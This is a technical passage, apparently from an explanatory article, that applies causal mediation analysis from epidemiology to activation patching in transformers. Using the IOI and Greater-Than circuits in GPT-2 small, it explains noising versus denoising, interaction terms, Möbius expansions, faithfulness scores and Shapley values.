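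Those averages are less meaningful for a network, because they are taken over prompts the researcher wrote rather than over an existing population of patients. A different set of templates may give a different answer. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel, as they did across the prompts in Vig and colleagues' study of attention heads, so the spread of each term across prompts matters as much as its mean.

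The mediator's reference level is the part of the four-way decomposition that transfers least well to language models. In medicine, the absence of a mediator is often a meaningful state, such as having no tumour or not smoking, and a health service might be able to bring it about. Zero has no comparable meaning for an attention head's output, and a mean output is only as meaningful as the prompts it is averaged over. A four-way decomposition of a head should therefore include a reason for the chosen ablation value or results for several values.

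No published study of a language model appears to report all four terms for a component, though doing so would take little extra work. Researchers who patch already have the first four outputs, and many also ablate components on the clean prompt. The missing run is usually the same ablation on the corrupted prompt.

### The dispute over mediated interaction

The mediated interaction doesn't depend on the ablation value, but epidemiologists disagree about what it means. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, treat it mainly as an accounting choice, since a researcher has to assign it to either the direct or the indirect effect. They call that choice "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. Hilkens and colleagues include it in both the percentage mediated and the percentage due to interaction, so those two percentages overlap.

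Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction can correspond to a recognisable biological process, and object that researchers usually treat it as a nuisance that blurs the line between direct and indirect effects. They illustrate their interpretation by contrasting reversible with irreversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is mediated interaction. High radiation exposure can damage the gonads permanently and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, so in that case the whole effect is PIE.

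This distinction has a direct counterpart in a network. If a head's clean output restores the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run, the effect resembles the radiation case. If the output contributes to the behaviour only when the rest of the model also processes the clean prompt, as with the head in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, the effect resembles the reflux case.

Ikram and VanderWeele, however, use a known mechanism to interpret the term, whereas a researcher studying a network has to infer the mechanism from the term. A mediated interaction of 1 shows that the head needs something else from the clean prompt but doesn't identify what, and "the rest of the model" may be hundreds of components. Ikram and VanderWeele's examples are also all positive interactions, in which the mediator needs the exposure, so they offer no interpretation of the negative interaction that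 an OR produces.

### Splitting the interaction between two heads

Adding a second mediator can show what a component interacts with. Gao and colleagues study how alcohol raises blood pressure through two mediators, body mass index and the liver enzyme GGT. They first consider the case where neither mediator affects the other. Two heads in the same layer of a transformer fit this case, because neither takes the other's output as input.

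Gao and colleagues divide the total effect into ten terms. One is a controlled direct effect with both mediators at reference levels, and three are reference interactions. Two are pure indirect effects, one for each mediator. The remaining four are what they call natural mediated interactions:

- between the treatment and mediator 1
- between the treatment and mediator 2
- between the two mediators
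- among all three

"Natural" means that each mediator takes a value it would have under treatment or baseline. For example, to measure the interaction between the treatment and mediator 1, Gao and colleagues leave mediator 2 at its baseline value. An earlier ten-term method by Bellavia and Valeri holds mediator 2 at a fixed reference level instead. If the mediators are two heads, the first method leaves the second head at its corrupted-prompt output, while the earlier method ablates it. Because Gao and colleagues use natural values, the ablation values again affect only the controlled direct effect and the reference interactions, which together make up PDE.

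For example, suppose Y = a + m₁ + m₂ + 2m₁m₂, where the prompt (a) and both heads (m₁ and m₂) go from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 5. A three-way decomposition for head 1 alone gives a PDE of 2, a PIE of 1 and a mediated interaction of 2. This shows that head 1 interacts with something, but not whether it is the prompt, head 2 or both. The ten-term version assigns the whole interaction to the pair of heads and gives zero for each head's interaction with the prompt. In general, when the heads don't affect each other, head 1's mediated interaction is the sum of its interaction with the prompt, its interaction with head 2 and the three-way term.

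The interaction between two heads still depends on the direction of patching. Gao and colleagues measure it with the treatment at baseline, which corresponds to denoising the heads separately and together in a corrupted run. They compare their method with that of Taguri and colleagues, who keep the treatment on, which corresponds to noising both heads in a clean run. The two results differ by the three-way interaction. In the example above they are equal, because the prompt doesn't change how the heads combine.

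### When one mediator affects the other

Heads in different layers are harder to separate, because the earlier one can change what the later one does. Gao and colleagues likewise assume that body mass index affects GGT but not the reverse. Their ten-term decomposition has a version for this case, in which mediator 2 responds whenever mediator 1 changes. The interaction between treatment and mediator 1 then includes any effect mediator 1 has through mediator 2. Ordinary activation patching works the same way, because later components recompute their outputs after the patched activation is inserted.

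Daniel and colleagues divided effects more finely. With two ordered mediators, an effect can travel along four paths: through neither mediator, through mediator 1 alone, through mediator 2 alone, or through mediator 1 and then mediator 2. To measure the effect along one path, a researcher changes that path from baseline to treatment while holding the other three fixed. Each of those three can be fixed at baseline or treatment, so each path has 2³ = 8 versions of its effect, making 32 path-specific effects in total.

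Picking one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, but Daniel and colleagues showed that only 24 of them always equal the total effect. These correspond to the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orders for switching the four paths from baseline to treatment one at a time. A single mediator gives two paths and two orders, which correspond to the splits PDE + TIE and TDE + PIE. Three ordered mediators give eight paths and therefore 8! = 40,320 orders.

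Many of these effects cannot be identified from any data on people without further assumptions. Isolating the path through mediator 2 alone, for example, can require an outcome in which body mass has its treated value while GGT responds as though body mass had its untreated value. Gao and colleagues leave such combinations out for this reason. In a network, experimenters routinely create them. They record the later head's output in a run where the earlier head is corrupted, then insert it into a run where the earlier head is clean. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, relies on the same kind of mixing. All 32 effects are differences between 16 outputs, one for each combination of clean and corrupted paths.

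Even when all 24 decompositions can be computed, the analyst has to choose what to report. Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over them, which gives a single set of four effects that sums to the total. For each effect, the two versions with the other three paths all at baseline or all at treatment get a weight of one quarter each, and the six mixed versions get one twelfth each. They know of no intuitive interpretation for these averages when there are two or more mediators, and recommend also reporting how much the versions vary. Their other options are to report only the effects of greatest interest for the question, often those with the other paths all at baseline, or to merge the path through both mediators with one of the single-mediator paths. For two heads, merging means deciding whether to attribute the effect that passes through both to the earlier head, which supplies the information,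 or to the later head, which uses it.

In a transformer, an effect through the earlier head "alone" avoids the later head under study, but it may still pass through MLPs and other heads on its way to the logits.

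## How large interactions are in activation patching

The decompositions include an interaction term but don't determine its size. If interactions were tiny in real transformers, noising and denoising would give nearly the same scores, and researchers could use whichever was convenient. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and left the comparison with noising to future work. Noising has since become the usual choice and is the default in *reward-lens*, which describes denoising as "the symmetric choice".

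Vaidvanathan and colleagues made the comparison by patching attention heads one at a time in both directions. They found that the interaction ranges from negligible to larger than either the PIE or the TIE, and that its size depends heavily on how the two prompts differ.

### Why every component has a bypass

All the attention heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it. From the point of view of any one head, the stream that leaves the attention layer is

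stream = this head's output + the stream that entered the layer + the other heads' outputs

The last two terms are the head's bypass, which carries information from the prompt to later layers without passing through the head. An MLP's bypass is the residual stream it reads from. In models such as Pythia, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, a head's bypass also includes the MLP in the same layer. Every component has a bypass because a transformer layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

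Patching a head changes its output but not its bypass. Later layers process the sum of the two nonlinearly, so the same change in the head's output can have a different effect depending on the bypass. Denoising combines a clean head output with a corrupted bypass, so it measures PIE. Noising combines a corrupted head output with a clean bypass, so it measures TIE, which is PIE plus the interaction.

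Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, and say that noising mixes in the interaction. This is accurate when the corrupted prompt is the baseline, but it can make PIE sound more fundamental than it is. PIE also depends on the state of the rest of the model, and if the two prompts swapped roles, noising would give the "pure" measurement, as in the smoking example.

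### The interaction as curvature

Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Both are vectors with as many entries as the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is an average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the stream's entries. The Hessian measures curvature, or how much the effect of pushing the stream in one direction changes as the stream moves in another.

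In the proof, the four runs give the stream four different values, which are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. PIE is the change in the logit difference along the side where the bypass is corrupted, and TIE is the change along the opposite side, where the bypass is clean. Each change is the slope added up along its side. Their difference is therefore the change in slope from one side to the other, added up over the parallelogram, which the averaged Hessian gives.

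Two small examples show how the sign arises. Suppose the stream has two entries, x and y, and the logit difference is x × y. The component raises x from 0 to 1 and the bypass raises y from 0 to 1. The second derivative across x and y is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the result is an AND. Now suppose the component and the bypass each add 1 to x, and the logit difference is 1.5x − 0.5x², which levels off as x grows. The second derivative is −1, so the interaction is −1. The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is an OR. A transformer's final normalisation can cause this kind of levelling off because it divides by the stream's size, which grows when two components push the same way.

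The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if later layers add the effects of the two changes, as a linear computation would, however far apart the prompts are. Otherwise, it can still be zero if positive and negative curvature cancel within the parallelogram.

The formula also explains why interactions are hard to detect with near-identical prompts. The interaction depends on the product of two changes, while PIE and TIE each depend only on the change in the component. If a milder corruption halves both changes, PIE and TIE roughly halve, but the interaction falls to roughly a quarter. If the prompts differ little enough, noising and denoising give nearly the same result, even in a model whose later layers are strongly nonlinear.

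Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested part of this on six IOI heads by moving each head's patched output gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The bypass still changed by the full amount, so under the formula the interaction should grow in proportion to the distance moved if the curvature is fairly even. It roughly did for all six heads. They also use this result to explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction on average, since changing "she" to "he" alters the prompt only slightly.

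Heimersheim and Nanda noticed something similar in practice. They say that denoising usually detects too little and noising usually detects a lot, and that a narrow set of prompts makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. A smaller interaction would bring the two closer together in this way.

### How well the two rankings agree

Researchers often use patching scores to rank components and then study those at the top. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore ranked all the attention heads by average PIE and again by average TIE, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were:

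| Task | What changes between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or the reverse | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapped names | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word that indicates gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | All the names, so that none repeats | 0.509 |

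In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01.

The two IOI results are the most informative because they use the same model, heads and task. Changing only the type of corruption lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509, so any claim that noising and denoising agree or disagree on IOI is incomplete unless it describes the corrupted prompts.

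Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement both change a single item but are at opposite ends of the table, so the amount of text that changes can't explain the pattern. The two corruptions with the lowest correlations both largely remove the problem the model has to solve. Unrelated names leave no repetition to detect, and a starting year of 01 makes nearly every ending late enough. Swapping names or changing a noun from singular to plural leaves the problem in place but changes the answer. Five results are too few to establish that this difference explains the pattern.

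Correlations on the last two tasks are even lower in some larger models. The correlation for IOI with unrelated names drops to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and the correlation for Greater-Than is only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These are the lowest figures reported in a comparison that also covered Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, so they aren't typical. Still, they give no reason to expect the disagreement to disappear as models grow.

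A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including heads that do almost nothing. On IOI with unrelated names, 92 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have an average PIE between −0.008 and +0.006, so their order matters little. But some of the largest disagreements on IOI concern heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified as central to the task, so the low correlation there does not come entirely from reshuffling heads with little effect.

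*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also reports that, in patching on 71 pairs of prompts, the attention layers with the highest scores had much larger effects under noising than under denoising. The paper describes these layers as "more necessary than sufficient", which corresponds to a positive interaction. But it ranks components by the mean of the two scores, which can't distinguish an AND from an OR.

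### Compiled transformers have few interactions

It is hard to check whether a patching method finds the right components, because nobody knows a trained model's full mechanism in advance. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using Tracr, which compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct mechanism is known from the program.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in the 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was smaller than 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

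This is because Tracr stores each of the program's variables in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects of the component and its bypass add up.

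A trained transformer has no such separation, so a good score on these programs may be a poor guide to how a method will perform on a real model. Noising and denoising give the same result for every component in 99 of the programs, so a benchmark made of those 99 can't reveal the errors that either would make on IOI. Compiled programs can still catch methods that fail even without interactions. To test how well a method handles interactions, a benchmark would need programs like the other 30, or trained models whose mechanisms researchers have established by other means.

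### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is one of the few cases where researchers can compare interactions with roles that others had already assigned to the heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 clean prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that has the same template but three unrelated names. The table gives average results, in logit difference, for 13 of the circuit's 26 heads. Ranks run from 1 for the most helpful of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to 144 for the most harmful.

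| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | Interaction | TIE (noising) | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
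| 9.7 | Backup name mover | 0.154 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 9 | 11 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 | 8 | 3 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
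| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The name movers have large positive PIEs and negative interactions. Inserting the clean output of head 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, a large part of the model's usual 3.56. Corrupting the same output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the clean run still favours the right name almost as strongly. The PIEs of the three name movers add up to 4.48, more than the model's usual logit difference, while their TIEs add up to only 0.20.

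For head 9.6, the interaction is large enough to reverse the sign of its effect. The head helps in a corrupted run, but corrupting it in a clean run *raises* the logit difference by 0.473, so a researcher who only noised it would conclude that it was harmful. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a similar reversal in epidemiology, from a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

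The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern, with PIEs near zero and positive interactions. (The main exception is head 0.1, a duplicate-token head with a PIE of −0.142.) These heads detect the repetition of "John", which helps steer the name movers towards "Mary". But the corrupted prompt names three other people instead, so the name movers can't copy "Mary" from it, and restoring the detection of the repetition has almost no effect on the logit difference. The PIEs near zero therefore largely result from the choice of corrupted prompt and aren't evidence that the heads are unimportant. Most S-inhibition heads have somewhat larger PIEs, but the interaction still accounts for most of their effect under noising.

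The negative name movers have negative PIEs because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their interactions are positive, so they reduce performance less in the clean run than in the corrupted run, although the difference is tiny for head 11.10.

A positive interaction can thus belong to a head that is necessary for the task or to one that works against the right answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore argue that the AND and OR gates of Heimersheim and Nanda cover only some of the relationships that produce interactions. PIE and the interaction together separate these heads better than the sign of the interaction alone. Even so, the eight backup name movers don't form a single group. Five have negative interactions, two have interactions close to zero, and head 9.7 has a clearly positive one.

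### Which heads each ranking misses

Ranking heads by noising puts 19 of the circuit's 26 heads in the top 26, while ranking them by denoising puts 14 there.

Noising misses name mover 9.6, four of the backup heads and both negative name movers. It also ranks the other name movers and several backup heads lower than denoising does. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to 15–128 under noising, although three of them stay in the top 26.

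Denoising finds all three name movers and seven of the eight backup heads, but misses many of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. It ranks only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26 (head 5.5, at rank 19), whereas noising finds all nine. Denoising also misses S-inhibition head 8.6, which is at the top of the noising ranking.

The two lists together contain 23 of the 26 heads. The missing three are the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2, which scores about −0.36 in both directions. They are missing only because the ranking runs from most helpful to most harmful. Ranking by absolute size would place all three in the top 26 in both directions.

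On IOI, patching with prompts for which noising and denoising agree can miss heads that rank highly with other prompts. With swapped names, interactions nearly vanish, but the noising ranking leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. This is probably because swapping the names throughout gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where a name still repeats and its first occurrence is in the same place. Heads that encode the repetition and its position have much the same output on both prompts, so patching them changes little, whether noising or denoising. The correlation of 0.919 between noising and denoising is therefore compatible with both rankings missing the same heads.

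This complicates Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to explore with small prompt changes, which help narrow down what each component tracks. They also recommend testing a range of corrupted prompts. The induction heads show that this matters because a single narrow change can hide a whole stage of the computation without producing any disagreement that would alert the researcher.

### The case for reporting interactions

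Vaidvanathan and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally report the interaction rather than try to remove it. Denoising removes it from each score but misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Using similar prompts shrinks it but can miss the same heads. Controlling for it completely would require searching every combination of components, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

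Their positive argument follows that of Ikram and VanderWeele, who held that a mediated interaction can itself be informative. In a language model, a large interaction suggests that a component's measured importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and so may not carry over to other prompts. It also identifies components that a ranking in one direction would misplace. If the interaction is small for every component, a researcher can rely on either ranking of single components for that set of prompts.

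Reporting both noising and denoising effects for each head takes far fewer runs than searching over combinations of heads. For one pair of prompts, noising each head in GPT-2 small separately takes 146 runs, including the clean and corrupted runs. Denoising each head as well brings the total to 290. Some newer methods already use both directions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores sets of heads by the effects of removing and restoring them together, so its scores include interactions within each set. The paper compares this method with one that ranks heads individually by denoising, but acknowledges that the two differ in both objective and search procedure. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of either change.

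The argument that interactions carry information about a head's role comes from a 2026 preprint and rests mainly on one circuit in one small model. The IOI circuit is unusually favourable for such a test because its heads fall into fairly distinct groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that where a function is spread across many components, an interaction would mix contributions and be hard to interpret. The roles are also not fully independent of the interactions, since Wang and colleagues used the same kind of unrelated-name prompts to find the heads.

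PIE also varies widely across the 1,000 prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average. Head 5.5 has an average PIE of 0.02, but its published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26, and its PIE is not close to zero on many individual prompts.

Finally, a head's interaction doesn't identify which other components are involved. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, several backup heads with negative interactions did not become more important, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that a head duplicates the name movers' work. Finding out what a head interacts with requires patching it together with other heads.

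## Interactions among components ablated together

Researchers ablate several components at once to find out which ones interact, or for other purposes such as testing a proposed circuit by ablating every head outside it. The damage often differs from what researchers would expect from the heads' individual scores.

### The Möbius expansion

Let Y(G) be the logit difference on the clean prompt with every component in a group G ablated, and Y(∅) the logit difference of the intact model. The damage from ablating the group is D(G) = Y(∅) − Y(G). If effects simply added up, ablating components A and B together would do as much damage as ablating each separately. The cross-component interaction is the difference:

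x(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

For three components, the interaction is what remains of the joint damage after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. In terms of damage alone, this comes to

x(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

The same procedure gives an interaction for a group of any size. If x(A) also stands for the single effect D(A), then

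D(G) = the sum of x(T) over every non-empty subset T of G

This is the Möbius expansion, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove for noising. The signs of the damage terms alternate with subset size, so in the full sum every smaller group's damage cancels and only D(G) remains. The proof uses only this cancellation, so the expansion is exact for any model and any kind of ablation.

Under noising, D(A) is A's total indirect effect (TIE), which includes A's mediated interaction. The damage from noising a group therefore consists of the components' pure indirect effects (PIEs), their mediated interactions and their cross-component interactions. Patching components one at a time can measure only the first two.

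A group of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit therefore have 67,108,863 terms, including 26 single effects, 325 pairwise interactions and 2,600 three-way interactions. Measuring every single and pairwise term takes only 352 runs per prompt, including the clean run, but stopping there means assuming that the rest are small.

### A three-way OR

Suppose each of three components can produce a behaviour alone. The outcome is 0 if all three are ablated and 1 otherwise. The table compares this with an AND, in which the behaviour requires all three.

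| | Three-way OR | Three-way AND |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating any one | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating any two | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating all three | 1 | 1 |
| Each pairwise interaction | 0 | −1 |
| Three-way interaction | 1 | 1 |

In the OR, every single-component effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, and the three-way term contains the whole effect. A researcher who tested every component and every pair would find no effect, although the behaviour depends entirely on these three components. With ten substitutes instead of three, every term up to the ninth order would be zero.

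Trained models are usually less extreme. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components tend to make up only part of what an ablated component contributed, so ablating one component still has a visible effect. But higher-order terms do occur. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured how the IOI name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers interact as groups. The three-way remainder after pairwise interactions between groups was 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. These figures come from the number of heads ablated in each group, so they don't identify which individual heads interact.

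A three-way interaction also equals the change in a pairwise interaction when the third component is ablated. In the three-way OR, A and B don't interact while C is intact, but when C is ablated they form a two-way OR with an interaction of 1. A search can therefore ablate some components first and then test others, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does to find backup heads.

If a search instead starts with all three components of the OR ablated, restoring any one of them restores the behaviour. Testing one component at a time therefore identifies all three, as denoising does in the two-way case.

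### Opposite signs for the same structure

Cross-component interactions measure damage, while mediated interactions measure the benefit of moving from corrupted to clean. This reverses the sign. For two components, the benefit version is

Y(both intact) − Y(only A intact) − Y(only B intact) + Y(neither intact)

and x(A, B) is exactly minus this quantity.

| Structure | Mediated interaction | Cross-component interaction |
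|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | Negative | Positive |
| AND: both are necessary | Positive | Negative |

A positive cross-component interaction means each component matters more once the other is ablated, as expected of substitutes, and a negative one means each matters less, as expected if one component depends on the other. A paper that defines the interaction on the logit difference rather than on damage will report the opposite signs.

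The sign is less useful for groups of three. In the table above, the three-way interaction is +1 for both the OR and the AND, so you need the pairwise terms to tell them apart.

### AND and OR in real circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that in real transformers an AND can be a serial dependence, such as a later attention head that needs the output of an earlier one, and an OR can be a set of parallel components, such as redundant backup heads.

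The IOI circuit contains clear examples of serial dependence. The S-inhibition heads rely on the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads and found a negative interaction in every case, from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Noising each head separately lowers the logit difference by a combined 2.296, but noising both together lowers it by only about 1.79.

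*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. It used ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, to look for all three types in the IOI task. The AND gates it found nearly always combined inputs with different functions, while the OR gates usually linked functions in nearby layers. ADDER gates spanned the longest distances and more often involved MLP outputs.

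However, a negative interaction between two groups is weaker evidence of serial dependence when each group is large. In each of several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five heads that behave most like induction heads, then the rest of the larger "community" they belong to, and then the whole community. In the four models where ablating the five heads alone mattered, the effects of the first two ablations added up to well over the effect of the third. Serial dependence would produce this result, but so would two unrelated ablations that each destroy most of the same ability, because the second would have little left to destroy.

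The AND/OR reading fails more clearly for components that work against the right answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found positive interactions in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover. The reading would make these heads substitutes, but S-inhibition heads help the model choose "Mary", while negative name movers lower Mary's logit. The interaction is positive because negative name movers lower that logit less when an S-inhibition head is ablated. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, shrinks the TIE of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. This is probably because the S-inhibition heads direct the negative name movers towards "Mary", just as they direct the name movers.

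Measuring heads in pairs thus distinguishes two groups that looked alike when measured one head at a time. The heads that detect the repetition and the negative name movers all have positive mediated interactions, but the two groups' interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

Even where every component helps, a circuit can depart from its expected structure. Michael Hanna and colleagues described the early MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit of GPT-2 small as a chain in which each MLP relies on those before it, except that MLP2 doesn't rely on MLP1. A simple chain would give negative interactions, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found them between MLP0 and each of the next three MLPs. But MLP2 has positive interactions with both MLP1 and MLP3. Ablating MLP1 lowers the outcome measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, while ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which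 is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that their functions overlap, so testing them separately understates how much they matter together. The interaction between MLP2 and MLP3 is positive even though MLP3 was expected to rely on MLP2, so a pair may combine dependence with overlap, and the sign shows only which effect is larger.

### Why ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit

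Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ablated large groups of heads by noising them at every position, using the same 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating all the heads does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The drops from ablating the circuit and the other heads separately add up to 6.19, so their cross-interaction is −2.52, allowing for rounding.

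Attention heads are the only components that carry information between tokens, and both prompts end in the same word. With every head ablated, the model therefore has the same information at the last token as it has on the prompt with unrelated names, and no particular basis for favouring "Mary" or "John". The drop of 3.68 roughly eliminates the model's usual preference for the right name, while the drop of 4.75 leaves it preferring the wrong one.

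The other 118 heads are responsible for that wrong preference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they favour the correct name in that case. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they now favour the wrong name. The cross-interaction is the difference between these two effects.

### What this does to faithfulness scores

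Faithfulness is the most common measure of whether a circuit explains a behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Vaidvanathan and colleagues express faithfulness as the gap between the full model and the circuit alone. A perfect score is 0, and the IOI circuit scores 1.44, a drop of about 40%. Wang and colleagues found a drop of 13% using mean ablation.

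That gap is the damage from ablating a group of 118 heads, so the Möbius expansion applies to it. The expansion contains 118 single effects and an enormous number of interactions, so adding up the heads' individual scores may not predict the gap.

The gap also does not determine how much the circuit contributes. Restoring the circuit to a model with every head ablated produces a gain of 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, while ablating the circuit in the intact model produces a drop of 4.75. Both figures are legitimate measures of the circuit's contribution, and they differ by the cross-interaction.

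A circuit can also score perfectly while leaving out relevant heads. Omitting redundant heads can leave the score unchanged, because ablating them does nothing while the heads they duplicate are intact. The effects of helpful and harmful heads can also cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with only half of the helpful components may appear to recover all of a model's performance, or more, if it also leaves out the harmful ones. They call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to use KL divergence to compare the circuit's full output distribution with the model's. This penalises any difference, even one that favours the right answer, but that includes differences unrelated to the task.

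### Shapley values conceal interactions

Because there are millions of possible interaction terms, researchers need a way to summarise them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants, gives each component one number. This number is the extra damage caused by ablating the component after those before it, averaged over every order in which the components could be ablated. This is equivalent to dividing each term of the Möbius expansion equally among the components in it.

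The values always sum to the joint damage, but they don't show how much of it comes from single effects and how much from interactions. In the three-way OR, the only term is the three-way interaction of 1, so each component gets 1/3. In the three-way AND, each component gets its single effect of 1, half of each of its two pairwise interactions of −1, and a third of the three-way interaction of 1: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. Three components that each contribute 1/3 independently also get 1/3 each. A researcher with only these values couldn't tell whether ablating one component would do none, some or all of the damage.

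Scores for pairs can have a similar problem, as Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) show in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* with a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Replacing any input with a random bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so knowing only one or two inputs doesn't help predict it, and the whole effect is a three-way interaction of +1/2 or −1/2. Pairwise scores that exclude this three-way interaction are all zero. The Shapley interaction index, which shares higher-order terms among pairs, gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, as if the inputs interacted two at a time.

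### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each component three numbers instead of one. They measure how much restoring a component improves the output in every possible context, meaning every combination of the other components being intact or ablated. From these gains they calculate:

- Unique contribution, U: the smallest gain in any context
- Redundant contribution, R: the gain with all the others ablated, minus the smallest gain
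- Synergistic contribution, S: the largest gain in any context, minus the gain with all the others ablated

The three numbers sum to the largest gain, and they separate the cases that Shapley values confuse.

| | Shapley value | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way OR | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-way AND | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three independent contributions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

But these three numbers are extremes, not averages, so a large S may reflect a single unusual context. They also don't show which components interact with each other. To identify those, Aghilar and colleagues calculate separate synergy and redundancy scores for each pair, again taking the largest value in any context, so a pair can score on both.

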